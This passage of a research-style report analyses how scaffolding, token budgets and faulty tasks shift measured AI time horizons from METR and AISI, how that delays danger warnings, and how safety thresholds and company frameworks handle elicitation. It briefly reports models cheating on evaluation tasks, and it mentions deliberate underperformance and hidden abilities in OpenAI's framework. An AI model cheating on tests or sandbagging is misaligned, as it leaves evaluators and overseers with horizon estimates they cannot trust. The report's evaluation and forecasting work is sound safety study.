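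Using ten times the tokens would lengthen the horizon further, by a factor of about 1.25 near saturation and about 4.5 on AISI's cyber tasks. Together with better scaffolding, that gives a factor of just under 2 for ordinary software tasks and about 6 for tasks where extra tokens keep helping. A user who can recognise correct work could instead spend the money on repeated attempts, which might bring the software figure closer to 3. Multiplying all of these gains together would overstate the total, because longer runs and repeated attempts turn many of the same failures into successes.

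| Change in the first year after release | Likely effect on the horizon |
|---|---|
| Better scaffold, same token budget | 1 to 2 times, central guess 1.4 |
| Better scaffold and ten times the budget, software tasks | about 2 times, or 3 with attempts that the user can check |
| Better scaffold and ten times the budget, tasks like AISI's | about 6 times |

At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 1.4 equals about two months of progress and a factor of 2 equals a little over four months. The best measured horizon grows about sevenfold in a year at that rate, so scaffolding would explain only a small part of the growth.

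The range excludes gains from further training by the developer. METR's result for GPT-4 began with a raw model, so its factor of 12 is weak evidence about a model that already has extensive training as an agent. The range also excludes gains from fixing a fault like the one in the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, and these could be larger than any in the table.

### How to measure it

A direct test would be to freeze a model and measure its horizon every year with the best scaffold then available. GPT-5 would be a suitable choice if OpenAI preserved the exact version. Its horizon on TH1.1 is 214 minutes, so even if better scaffolds tripled it, it would be under 11 hours, within the limit of about 16 hours that METR's suite can measure. An open-weight model would be safer, because anyone could check that the weights hadn't changed.

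Each year the evaluators would need four sets of runs on the same private tasks.

| Setup | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold and token budget | Checks that the tasks and the model service haven't changed |
| Best current scaffold, original token budget | Measures the effect of scaffolding |
| Best current scaffold, original cost in dollars | Adds the effect of cheaper inference |
| Best current scaffold, budget raised until results level off | Estimates the most that the old weights can do |

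A separate version of the test could allow fine-tuning, to measure what extra training adds beyond the scaffold's gain. The evaluators should choose the scaffold using development tasks that are separate from the scored ones, and forbid it from calling a newer model. A newer model could still help write the scaffold, as long as that model hadn't seen the scored tasks.

The test would have to be larger than METR's current comparisons, which can reliably detect an increase in the horizon only if it is about a doubling or more. Detecting a 1.5-fold increase would require roughly three times as many independent tasks, most of them long enough for planning, memory and teamwork to matter.

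## Do under-elicited evaluations make warnings arrive late?

If an evaluation finds only part of what agents can do, agents will pass a danger threshold before the published figures reach it. On METR's software tasks, the shortfalls estimated so far would delay a warning by roughly one to four months. On AISI's cyber tasks, using the smaller of two token budgets would delay it by six months or more. A forecast based on AISI's November 2025 growth-rate estimate would have been off by even more, mainly because horizons later grew faster than estimated.

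### How long is the delay?

Suppose the horizon that agents can achieve with thorough elicitation doubles every D months, and an evaluation always finds 1/g of it. Agents cross a threshold T when their achievable horizon reaches T. The measured horizon reaches T only when the achievable one has grown to g × T, which takes another log₂(g) doublings. Therefore

delay = D × log₂(g)

| Why the measured horizon is too short | g | D | Delay |
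|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks, as in the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.28 | 4.3 months | 1.5 months |
| A better scaffold that the evaluator missed | 1.7 | 4.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Any cause that halves the horizon | 2 | 4 months | 4 months |
| AISI's smaller token budget, older growth rate | 7 | 4.7 months | 13 months |
| AISI's smaller token budget, recent growth rate | 7 | 67–91 days | 6–8 months |

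For AISI's sevenfold gap, a delay of 6 to 8 months is a better estimate than 13 months, because it uses a doubling time of 67 to 91 days, which describes the newest models, as the gap does. The 13-month estimate uses a doubling time of 4.7 months, which comes from older models.

Faster growth shortens the delay but doesn't make it safer. When the evaluator reports that agents have crossed the threshold, the best agents already have g times the threshold horizon, regardless of D. With faster growth, agents also improve more while people prepare a response. In six months, horizons grow about 2.4-fold if they double every 4.7 months, about fourfold if they double every 91 days, and about sevenfold if they double every 67 days.

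The time needed to run and publish a test adds to the delay. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and METR added its horizon to the public chart on 4 February 2026. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a two-month wait delays a warning as much as underestimating the horizon by a factor of 1.4.

### Why the gap can grow

The formula assumes that g stays the same from model to model. On AISI's cyber tasks it has not, because the trend is steeper with the larger token budget. If the well-resourced horizon doubles every D_high and the measured one every D_low, their ratio doubles every

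1 / (1/D_high − 1/D_low)

If D_low is 79 days, the middle of the recent range, a trend that is 60% steeper gives a D_high of about 49 days, and the ratio between the two measured horizons doubles every 132 days. An evaluator who compared the two budgets once, found no difference and kept using the smaller one would underestimate the larger-budget horizon by a factor of about 2.6 after six months.

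The delay now also depends on the threshold. AISI puts the frontier time horizon at roughly 2 hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. The small-budget test therefore shows agents crossing a 2-hour threshold today, but on these trends agents with the large budget crossed it about 4.6 months ago. Agents with the large budget are crossing a 14-hour threshold today, and the small-budget test will show that crossing in about 7.3 months. Each doubling of the threshold lengthens the delay by D_low − D_high, or about 30 days.

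If token needs are proportional to task length, the gap should stop growing at a factor of about 20. With horizons doubling every 79 days, the delay would then level off at about 11 months.

### When a short measurement does no harm

A constant bias cancels if the evaluator uses the same setup to set the threshold and to test later models. Suppose experience shows that agents with a measured horizon of 4 hours can't do a dangerous task, and the evaluator sets the alarm at 16 measured hours. If the setup halves every horizon, the true figures are 8 and 32 hours. Agents are still two doublings from the alarm, so it will go off at the intended time. But it will go off late if g grows, because the first model that can do the task will then exceed its measured horizon by a larger factor than the models used to set the threshold did.

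METR bases its judgment of what horizon would be dangerous partly on experience with deployed systems whose horizons it has already measured. That experience includes what users achieve with better tools than METR's tests used, so the comparison already accounts for some of the elicitation gap.

A safety margin also protects against a short measurement. If the evaluator acts when the measured horizon reaches T/m, the delay becomes

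D × log₂(g/m)

With a fourfold margin, a twofold gap and a doubling time of four months, the result is −4, which means the warning comes four months early. For a warning to come early, the margin has to exceed the gap at the time of the warning, and a margin that is generous today may be too small for later models.

### METR's forecast of November 2025

A METR forecast allows a partial test. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed whether anything OpenAI might build in the next six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold or sustain itself outside human control. It estimated how fast OpenAI's horizons had grown, resampling its data to get a range of growth rates and starting points. It then extrapolated from each starting point as if OpenAI had already had the model for 60 days, since developers may use a model internally before releasing it. METR took the 97.5th percentile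 of the results for each date as its worst case, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

METR believed most reasonable versions of this calculation would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. It therefore judged the risk low, provided that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute broke the trend.

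The worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to reach the 20-hour bound. If every OpenAI model's horizon was 28% longer than measured, which is the increase from removing the faulty tasks, the worst case becomes about 17 hours. If every horizon was 1.7 times as long as measured, it becomes about 23 hours and exceeds the bound. METR's most generous recalculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 5 hours 15 minutes, would raise the worst case to 26 hours if the same correction applied to earlier models. METR called 5 hours 15 minutes far from concerning, which is reasonable for the model itself but less clearly so for a forecast that starts from it. Still, exceeding the bound this way requires both an extreme growth rate and a sizeable measurement error.

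### What METR measured afterwards

OpenAI's next models stayed well below the worst case. METR estimated time horizons of 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, 6 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.3-Codex and 5 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.4, whose result it published on 10 April 2026. The first two estimates may be slightly too high if they predate METR's March correction.

These figures come from TH1.1, while the forecast used the older TH1 suite. On TH1.1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes, about 1.5 times its TH1 figure. Scaling the forecast's worst case by the same factor would give nearly 20 hours, three times the longest horizon METR measured for the three later models. From November to April, OpenAI's best horizon grew about as much as the older seven-month doubling time would predict.

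GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder test. METR published its result on 26 June, so under METR's 60-day assumption OpenAI could have had the model in late April. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure. This is also below the worst case, though METR's interval extends to 40 hours.

METR also correctly forecast that agents would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. It had expected 80% horizons to be around four times shorter than 50% horizons. For the three models up to GPT-5.4, they were six to eight times shorter, at 47 to 55 minutes.

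However, this kind of comparison cannot reveal under-elicitation, because METR used broadly similar methods to make the forecast and to check it. If both figures are too short by the same factor, they still agree. The check therefore provides almost no evidence about how much longer the horizons would have been with a better setup, although it is good evidence that OpenAI's measured trend did not break upwards.

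Some models also have no measured time horizon. In METR's chart, last updated in May, these include GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that exceeded AISI's trend for cyber tasks. METR says its reporting should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Other developers and the end of the scale

The measured horizons of Anthropic's models grew faster. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to the chart on 8 May. The second figure exceeds METR's worst-case estimate for OpenAI in April, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. The comparison is uncertain because the task suite changed. Opus 4.5's horizon was only 11% longer on the new suite, TH1.1, and applying that correction to Mythos Preview gives at least 14 hours on the old scale. Applying the larger correction for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max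 reduces the lower limit to about 11 hours, which is below the worst-case estimate.

METR's forecast was about OpenAI, so these results do not refute it. But anyone who had treated it as an upper limit for the whole industry would have been warned late. Better elicitation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not have prevented that, because Mythos Preview was a different model from a different company.

A worse problem is that the task suite can't reliably measure horizons this long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it can't tell whether Mythos Preview's horizon is above or below 20 hours. The suite was less suitable still in November, when even METR's composite agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours on it, less than the worst case METR was forecasting. TH1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which METR says lowered the upper limit of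 Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. Even so, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated.

The delay formula doesn't apply beyond the longest tasks in the evaluation. If those tasks are too few or too short, a warning about a 20-hour threshold has to wait until someone builds harder tasks and pays people to do them. Better elicitation brings this problem on sooner, because more models reach the limit of what the tasks can measure.

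### AISI's revised growth estimates

AISI's cyber results show more clearly how a forecast based on past growth can fail. AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI kept the same token limit throughout, so a growing budget did not cause the apparent acceleration.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the growth rate from that of the budget. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens. Reaching 14 hours from there takes about 5.7 doublings, or 46 months at one doubling every eight months and 27 months at one every 4.7 months. But within about a year, AISI put the frontier at roughly 14 hours with the large budget.

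In the same period, the small-budget horizon reached only about 2 hours. At the recent pace, it would take another 7 months to reach 14 hours, or 19 months in total. A forecaster who knew the true growth at the small budget would therefore still have been 7 months late. The rest of each forecast's error comes from the growth rate.

| Growth estimate | Forecast for 14 hours | Late because of the growth rate | Late because of the small budget |
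|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (8 months) | 46 months | about 26 months | about 7 months |
| February 2026 (4.7 months) | 27 months | about 8 months | about 7 months |

AISI did not make these forecasts. They are extrapolated from its growth rates, and AISI warns that its fitted trend is not a prediction. Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily on the trend line, and the 14-hour estimate is longer than the longest task in the suite. The table is mainly useful for comparing the effects of the growth rate and the budget. In November the wrong growth rate mattered far more than the budget, but after the revision the two mattered about equally.

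In general, an evaluator can separate the effect of better elicitation from model progress by changing one at a time. Running the same model with a better setup measures the effect of elicitation, while running successive models with the same setup measures whatever progress that setup can bring out. By the earlier estimate, the large budget barely lengthened horizons a year ago, so testing with it in late 2025 would probably not have warned AISI of the jump. Repeating the test on each new model would have shown the budget's effect growing.

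Models can also change after an evaluator tests them. After its first assessment of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. Better elicitation might not have produced this result from the older weights, so it should count as progress unless someone reruns both versions with the same setup and finds otherwise.

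Forecasters who work directly with these measurements have been surprised too. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who had joined METR revisited the predictions for 2026 she had made on 14 January. Her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative with ten months of the year left.

The delay caused by under-elicitation is hard to estimate, partly because METR's data fit more than one growth curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, finds that time horizons double about every 4.3 months if the growth rate is constant, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. An evaluation that measures half the time horizon an agent could reach with better elicitation would then be one doubling time late, or 3.7 to 5.1 months. But an accelerating growth rate fits the data about as well. In that case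 the delay shrinks over time, while a forecast based on past growth falls further behind.

### Why a short horizon may still warn early

METR's main reply to worries about underestimation is that benchmarks usually overstate how well agents do real work. It mentions agents that solved hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers found little or no productivity gain from AI, even on short tasks, although the models of the time had horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability.

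There are good reasons to expect such an offset. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work often depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. Developers also train models on automatically graded problems, which resemble benchmark tasks more than ordinary work and so give models an advantage on benchmarks. METR notes that avoiding this advantage would require graded tasks more realistic than those the developers have.

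If a benchmark overstates the relevant real-world horizon by a factor r, the delay becomes

D × log₂(g/r)

With g = 2 and r = 4, the warning comes one doubling early. The offset protects people only if r is larger than g, and nobody has measured r for the dangers METR is concerned with. METR found horizons on visual computer tasks 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. But r varies between dangers, and a model that does badly on visual tasks may still be able to automate research done entirely in code.

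METR argues that agents with an 80% horizon of under an hour are unlikely to make research ten times faster. If reviewing and correcting an agent's code takes people more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it, the work can't speed up tenfold. A tenfold speedup would therefore require almost complete automation with little oversight. This argument depends more on reliability than on the exact 50% horizon, so it would still hold if better elicitation doubled the 50% horizon.

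The offset is least reassuring for cyberattacks. Extra tokens help most when success can be checked, and an attacker can often check whether an exploit worked, so g is large. Meanwhile, r may be small because the test resembles the real activity, though it is probably still above one, since AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and the agent starts with access already gained. An evaluator who assumes that r cancels g would be applying the offset from messy office work to the field where elicitation matters most.

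The productivity study is also dated, because it tested tools from early 2025 and agents have since improved at the kind of work it covered. If r shrinks as models become more robust, the same test setup will go from giving early warnings to giving late ones.

### When the measured horizon is too long

The estimate can also be too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested several reasonable changes to the analysis, and most shortened the newest models' 50% horizons. Opus 4.6's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. The difference comes almost entirely from the public research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

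Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Very long time estimates are more likely to be too high, just as the top scorers on a noisy test tend to have been lucky. METR estimated the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks. METR considers these corrections very uncertain.

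If 5 hours 20 minutes were right, the published figure would be 2.25 times too long. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, a warning based on the published figure would come five months early, enough to offset the delay from an elicitation gap of a factor of 2. The two errors are similar in size only by coincidence, so this is no reason to worry less about elicitation. The statistical errors mostly affect models near the upper end of the scale, and a larger task suite would remove much of them.

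By contrast, METR's corrections mostly lengthen 80% horizons. Alternative curves make recent ones up to twice as long, so a warning tied to an 80% threshold could be about four months late even with perfect elicitation. But according to the independent reanalysis, the 80% horizon would be about ten times shorter if METR accounted for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. So an evaluator can't assume that requiring a higher success rate makes the warning safer.

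### False alarms from trying too hard

An evaluator who always takes the highest figure will eventually raise a false alarm. For example, counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheated passes as successes would have put its time horizon far above METR's earlier bound of 20 hours. If its horizon without cheating is 11.3 hours, the alarm would have come about 20 months before the trend reaches the reported level. Scores for the luckiest of many attempts, or for a combination of agents that nobody could run in practice, can also cause false alarms.

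If time horizons grow exponentially, some false alarms are just early warnings. An alarm meant for 20 hours that went off for a model at 11.3 hours would be about three and a half months early, because 11.3 is less than one doubling below 20. Few people would mind that if the alternative was a late warning about a catastrophe. An alarm 20 months early would be a bigger problem, because a developer that delays a useful model for no reason may take the next warning less seriously.

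METR avoided the false alarm by using OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend. But AISI's experience shows that trends can break quickly, so METR could not have relied on past growth alone to distinguish a real jump in ability from an apparent one caused by cheating.

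## How should the setup be chosen, reported and built into safety thresholds?

A published time horizon is much easier to interpret if the evaluator also lists the settings used and shows how the horizon changes with them. Much of this adds little to the cost of an evaluation, because the data come from runs that evaluators already do. Running hard tasks with large token budgets and retesting older models cost more. Company frameworks and EU rules now call for good elicitation, but in such general terms that two evaluators could comply and still report very different horizons.

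### Curves instead of single scores

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a curve of capability across budgets instead of a score at one budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a lower bound. The high-budget end indicates what a well-funded group could do, and the low-budget end indicates what almost anyone could do.

The curve requires only the runs at the largest budget, so that budget determines the cost. With a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular, a security company that ran parallel tests with a 1,000-turn limit, paid under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few. At $10 a run, METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model would cost $10,000, which is modest compared with the cost of one or two weeks of staff time. Budgets like MirrorCode's,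 where one run cost $2,600, are affordable only for a few tasks.

A curve can also flatten because a time limit or a cap on turns stops the agent before it reaches the token limit. Raising the token limit then changes nothing, and the result can be mistaken for a real plateau. A report therefore has to list every limit, not just the one on tokens.

### Matched budgets and the minimum informative budget

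Comparing model generations at the same budgets avoids mistaking the effect of a larger budget for progress. Where the budgets differed, the evaluator can cut the longer runs off at the smaller limit. METR could compare GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 at 8 million tokens this way, though GPT-5 might have worked faster if it had been given the lower limit. Comparing generations at a larger budget requires new runs of the older model, which the developer may have withdrawn. Scaffolds also use tokens so differently that equal token counts don't guarantee equal amounts of work, so it helps to report the cost in dollars too.

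The shared range has to extend far enough to be useful for the newest model. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more computation. McFadyen and colleagues use a related measure, the slope at the end of the curve:

slope = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the success rate in percentage points with budget B. Their threshold is one point per tenfold increase in budget, so a curve counts as levelling off if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. On AISI's 71 cyber tasks with five attempts each, one run is worth 0.28 points, so a curve would count as levelling off if the last doubling added one success, but not if it added two.

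A tolerance on the horizon itself would be easier to interpret. For example, an evaluator could accept a budget if the last doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by less than 7%, which corresponds to the slope of one tenth that Ord used for his saturation point. METR's check on Opus 4.5, which used four times the tokens, is more expensive but more reliable, because agents that rush to submit near a limit distort the end of the curve. Either check has to be repeated for each new model.

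### Cost per success

Irregular proposed another way to choose a budget, which AISI also uses:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts succeed, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake.

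In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a task ten times. Six attempts succeed, after 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 30 million tokens, and the other four never do. Tokens cost 20 cents per million.

| Token limit | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 10% | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| 6 million | 30% | $11.40 | $3.80 |
| 8 million | 40% | $14.20 | $3.55 |
| 12 million | 50% | $19.00 | $3.80 |
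| 30 million | 60% | $37.00 | $6.17 |
| 50 million | 60% | $53.00 | $8.83 |

Someone who can tell whether an attempt has succeeded, and can start a new one if it hasn't, should stop each attempt at 8 million tokens, where the expected cost per success is lowest.

AISI suggests that finding this low point lets an evaluator estimate capability well without overspending. In the example, however, a limit of 8 million tokens misses a third of the successes. Raising the limit to 30 million costs $22.80 more and adds two successes, at $11.40 each. A business might refuse to pay three times the usual price, but an attacker with a valuable target would not. The low point is therefore a good budget for estimating what is economical, but estimating what is possible requires at least that much.

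The calculation should also use hard tasks, as AISI's does. In a mixed set, easy tasks supply most of the successes and shift the low point towards a budget too small for the long tasks that determine the horizon.

### Several scaffolds, and the luck of the best one

Testing several scaffolds and reporting the best result reduces the risk of underestimating a model's ability because of an unsuitable scaffold. But each additional scaffold requires another full set of runs, and the best result is partly due to luck.

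The size of this bias depends on the noise in METR's horizon estimates. For Opus 4.5, the standard error was about 0.54 doublings. If the errors of different scaffolds have a correlation of 0.75, the independent part of each scaffold's error has a standard deviation of 0.54 × √(1 − 0.75), or 0.27 doublings. Picking the best of four equally good scaffolds then overstates the horizon by an average of 1.03 × 0.27 doublings, or about 20%. With two scaffolds, the bias is about 11%.

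METR avoids this bias by using separate development tasks, but an evaluator with a small development set may pick the wrong scaffold. If an evaluator can do two full sets of runs, publishing both horizons is better than publishing only the longer one.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

AISI wants to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but lists whether this is possible as an open question. The simplest method is to extend the curve of success rate against token budget. In AISI's example, a model goes from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If every doubling of the budget adds the same amount, the gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would then have seen about 17.5% success, and could have predicted the 30% by assuming the same gain for each further doubling.

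The same method would have overestimated Opus 4.5's results on METR's tasks, where the larger budget made little difference. It can also underestimate results, because low-budget runs contain no successes on the tasks that need a large budget. Counting intermediate steps, as AISI does in its simulated network attacks, would provide some evidence about those tasks.

For now, forecasts are safer for deciding where to spend money. An evaluator could run every task with a small budget, then test a random sample of the unsolved ones with a large budget. If the agent solves many more of the sampled tasks than forecast, the remaining unsolved tasks need the large budget too.

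### A frozen series and an updated one

A single series of time horizons can't both measure a trend, which requires an unchanged setup, and show the most a model can do, which requires a setup that keeps improving. A frozen scaffold gradually starts to hold models back, as the standard one for ARC-AGI-3 did. But if the evaluator keeps updating the setup, nobody can tell how much of the growth in horizons comes from the models.

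Publishing two series, one with a frozen setup and one with the best setup available at the time, solves most of this. In the hypothetical example below, an evaluator tests three successive models both ways.

| Model | Horizon with frozen setup | Horizon with best setup at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Second | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Third | 8 hours | 16 hours |

The frozen series shows two doublings and the updated one about 2.7. To explain the difference, the evaluator reruns the first model with the newest setup and gets a horizon of 3 hours. With that setup, the horizon grew from 3 to 16 hours, or 2.4 doublings. The models therefore account for 2.4 of the 2.7 doublings and the better setup for 0.3. The frozen series understated the models' progress by 0.4 doublings.

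Maintaining a frozen series requires a second set of runs for each model and an occasional rerun of an old one. AISI already does something similar by reporting horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens. METR shows its two task suites side by side, but the older series stops in November 2025. Any frozen series eventually ends because models come to solve nearly all its tasks. Before that happens, the evaluator should test several models with both the old setup and its replacement to join the two series.

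The updated series should determine when a safety threshold has been reached. The frozen series is better for estimating how fast the next models will approach that threshold.

### What company frameworks require

Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific since 2023. The first version of its policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer in scale below each danger threshold. Anthropic dropped both in October 2024 because specific methods can become outdated and the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise buffer.

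Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) replaced them with a general standard. Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get dangerous results from a model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's, including scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It also had to test model versions without safety training that might hide an ability, and to forecast informally how much the results would improve with better elicitation before the next round of testing. A new assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The second trigger covered released models that had not changed.

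That version also had a checkpoint for autonomously doing "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks", which is similar to a time horizon. The checkpoint didn't specify a success rate, token budget or scaffold. On METR's first suite, GPT-5's time horizon reached the lower end of that range at a 50% success rate but was far below it at 80%.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no separate elicitation standard. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk and to produce a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Older models therefore come up for review regularly, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun their tests with newer scaffolds. It requires outside review only in limited cases, such as when a report on a model that can automate AI research is heavily redacted.

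The definition of that ability does include a limit on cost, which is rare. One way to meet the definition is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs", which the policy defines as within a factor of five. If this means up to five times the human cost, o3 would have been cheap enough even at its full horizon, where it cost $350 an hour, about three times Ord's figure for a human engineer.

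Frequent retesting can also lead to rushed work. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking for step-by-step reasoning. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late to improve its elicitation, and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing. Retesting an old model with a ready-made scaffold would take less effort than a full assessment, so the two could follow different schedules.

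OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to "measure the full extent of model capabilities" before release. It relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases and on periodic deeper investigations. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI may find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on its capabilities. The second option matters because even fine-tuning can fail to recover a hidden ability. The framework lists long-range autonomy, the category closest to time horizons, as a research area without a numerical threshold.

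*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability. That is the right principle, but decision-makers also need an estimate of how far the true ability might exceed that bound. The same commentary notes that the framework does not discuss details of the capability tests.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework on 1 September to place GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It described what the model could do "with the right tools and access", so the judgement depends on the setup, but the phrase doesn't specify what that setup is.

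The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses the time between tests more directly. It uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds, which are meant to show when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. It calls for appropriate scaffolding and regular testing but sets no budget or fixed testing interval.

### What the EU code adds

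Company frameworks served as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code's safety chapter covers most of the problems with setups. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, match what relevant misusers could achieve, and reflect the tools and scaffolds people are expected to use. The code lists run-time computation, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning as things to adjust. Safety margins must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. Signatories generally have to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

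The code is still vague about amounts. "State of the art" could mean 10 million tokens or a billion, and no rule sets the size of the margin. Fixed numbers would soon be out of date, as Anthropic found. A rule could instead require developers to show that a larger budget no longer changes the result or, if it does, to publish the curve of results against budget.

### Turning a horizon into an alarm

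A safety margin can be built from the gaps it has to cover. For a model about to be released, the measured horizon that should trigger an alarm is

alarm = T / (possible elicitation gap × possible gain before the next test)

where T is the horizon considered dangerous. Suppose T is 20 hours and the next test is six months away. METR's scaffold comparison could have missed a factor of about 1.7. If later scaffolds can double a horizon in a year, they can add a factor of about 1.4 in six months. The alarm should then go off at 20 / (1.7 × 1.4), or about 8.4 hours.

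These values are cautious. Assuming no elicitation gap and the central guess of 1.4 for a full year of scaffolding gains, the alarm would be at about 17 hours. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the cautious alarm comes a little over four months earlier than that. For cyber tasks, the margin would have to be several times larger unless the original test already used a large token budget.

### A minimal report

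The report below is for an invented model, with figures similar to METR's. It includes the settings that can change the horizon substantially.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and test date; safety filters off; highest reasoning setting, up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call |
| Tasks | 228 software tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer; none excluded |
| Scaffold | ReAct-style loop, code published; chosen from three on 20 separate development tasks |
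| Tools and memory | Bash and Python, no internet; compaction at 130,000 tokens |
| Limits per run | 32 million tokens (input, output and reasoning); 48 hours; no cap on turns |
| Attempts | Six per task, averaged; one submission each; no feedback on correctness |
| Elicitation work | Two engineers for two weeks; no fine-tuning |
| Information from the developer | Setup guide; statement, not verified, that it knows of no much better technique |
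| Review | All runs flagged for cheating, plus random samples of passes and failures |
| 50% horizon | 6 hours (95% interval: 3 to 12 hours) |
| 80% horizon | About 70 minutes |
| 50% horizon at smaller budgets | 5.2 hours at 8 million tokens; 5.8 hours at 16 million |
| 50% horizon if cheated runs count as successes | 8 hours |
| 50% horizon with second-best scaffold | 5.6 hours |
| 50% horizon with frozen setup | 4.5 hours |
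| Cost of main runs | $12 on average, $70 at most, about $16,400 in total |
| Next test | Within six months, using the best scaffold then available |

The last doubling of the token budget lengthened the horizon by only 3%, so a shortage of tokens probably had little effect on the result. Multiplying 6 hours by the cautious margin of 1.7 × 1.4 gives about 14 hours, below the 20-hour threshold. Counting every cheated run as a success would raise this to about 19 hours, still below the threshold. But the upper end of the interval, 12 hours, becomes nearly 29 hours with the same margin, so the evaluator can't confidently rule out that the model will cross the threshold before the next test. Adding more long tasks would reduce that uncertainty more than raising the token budget again.
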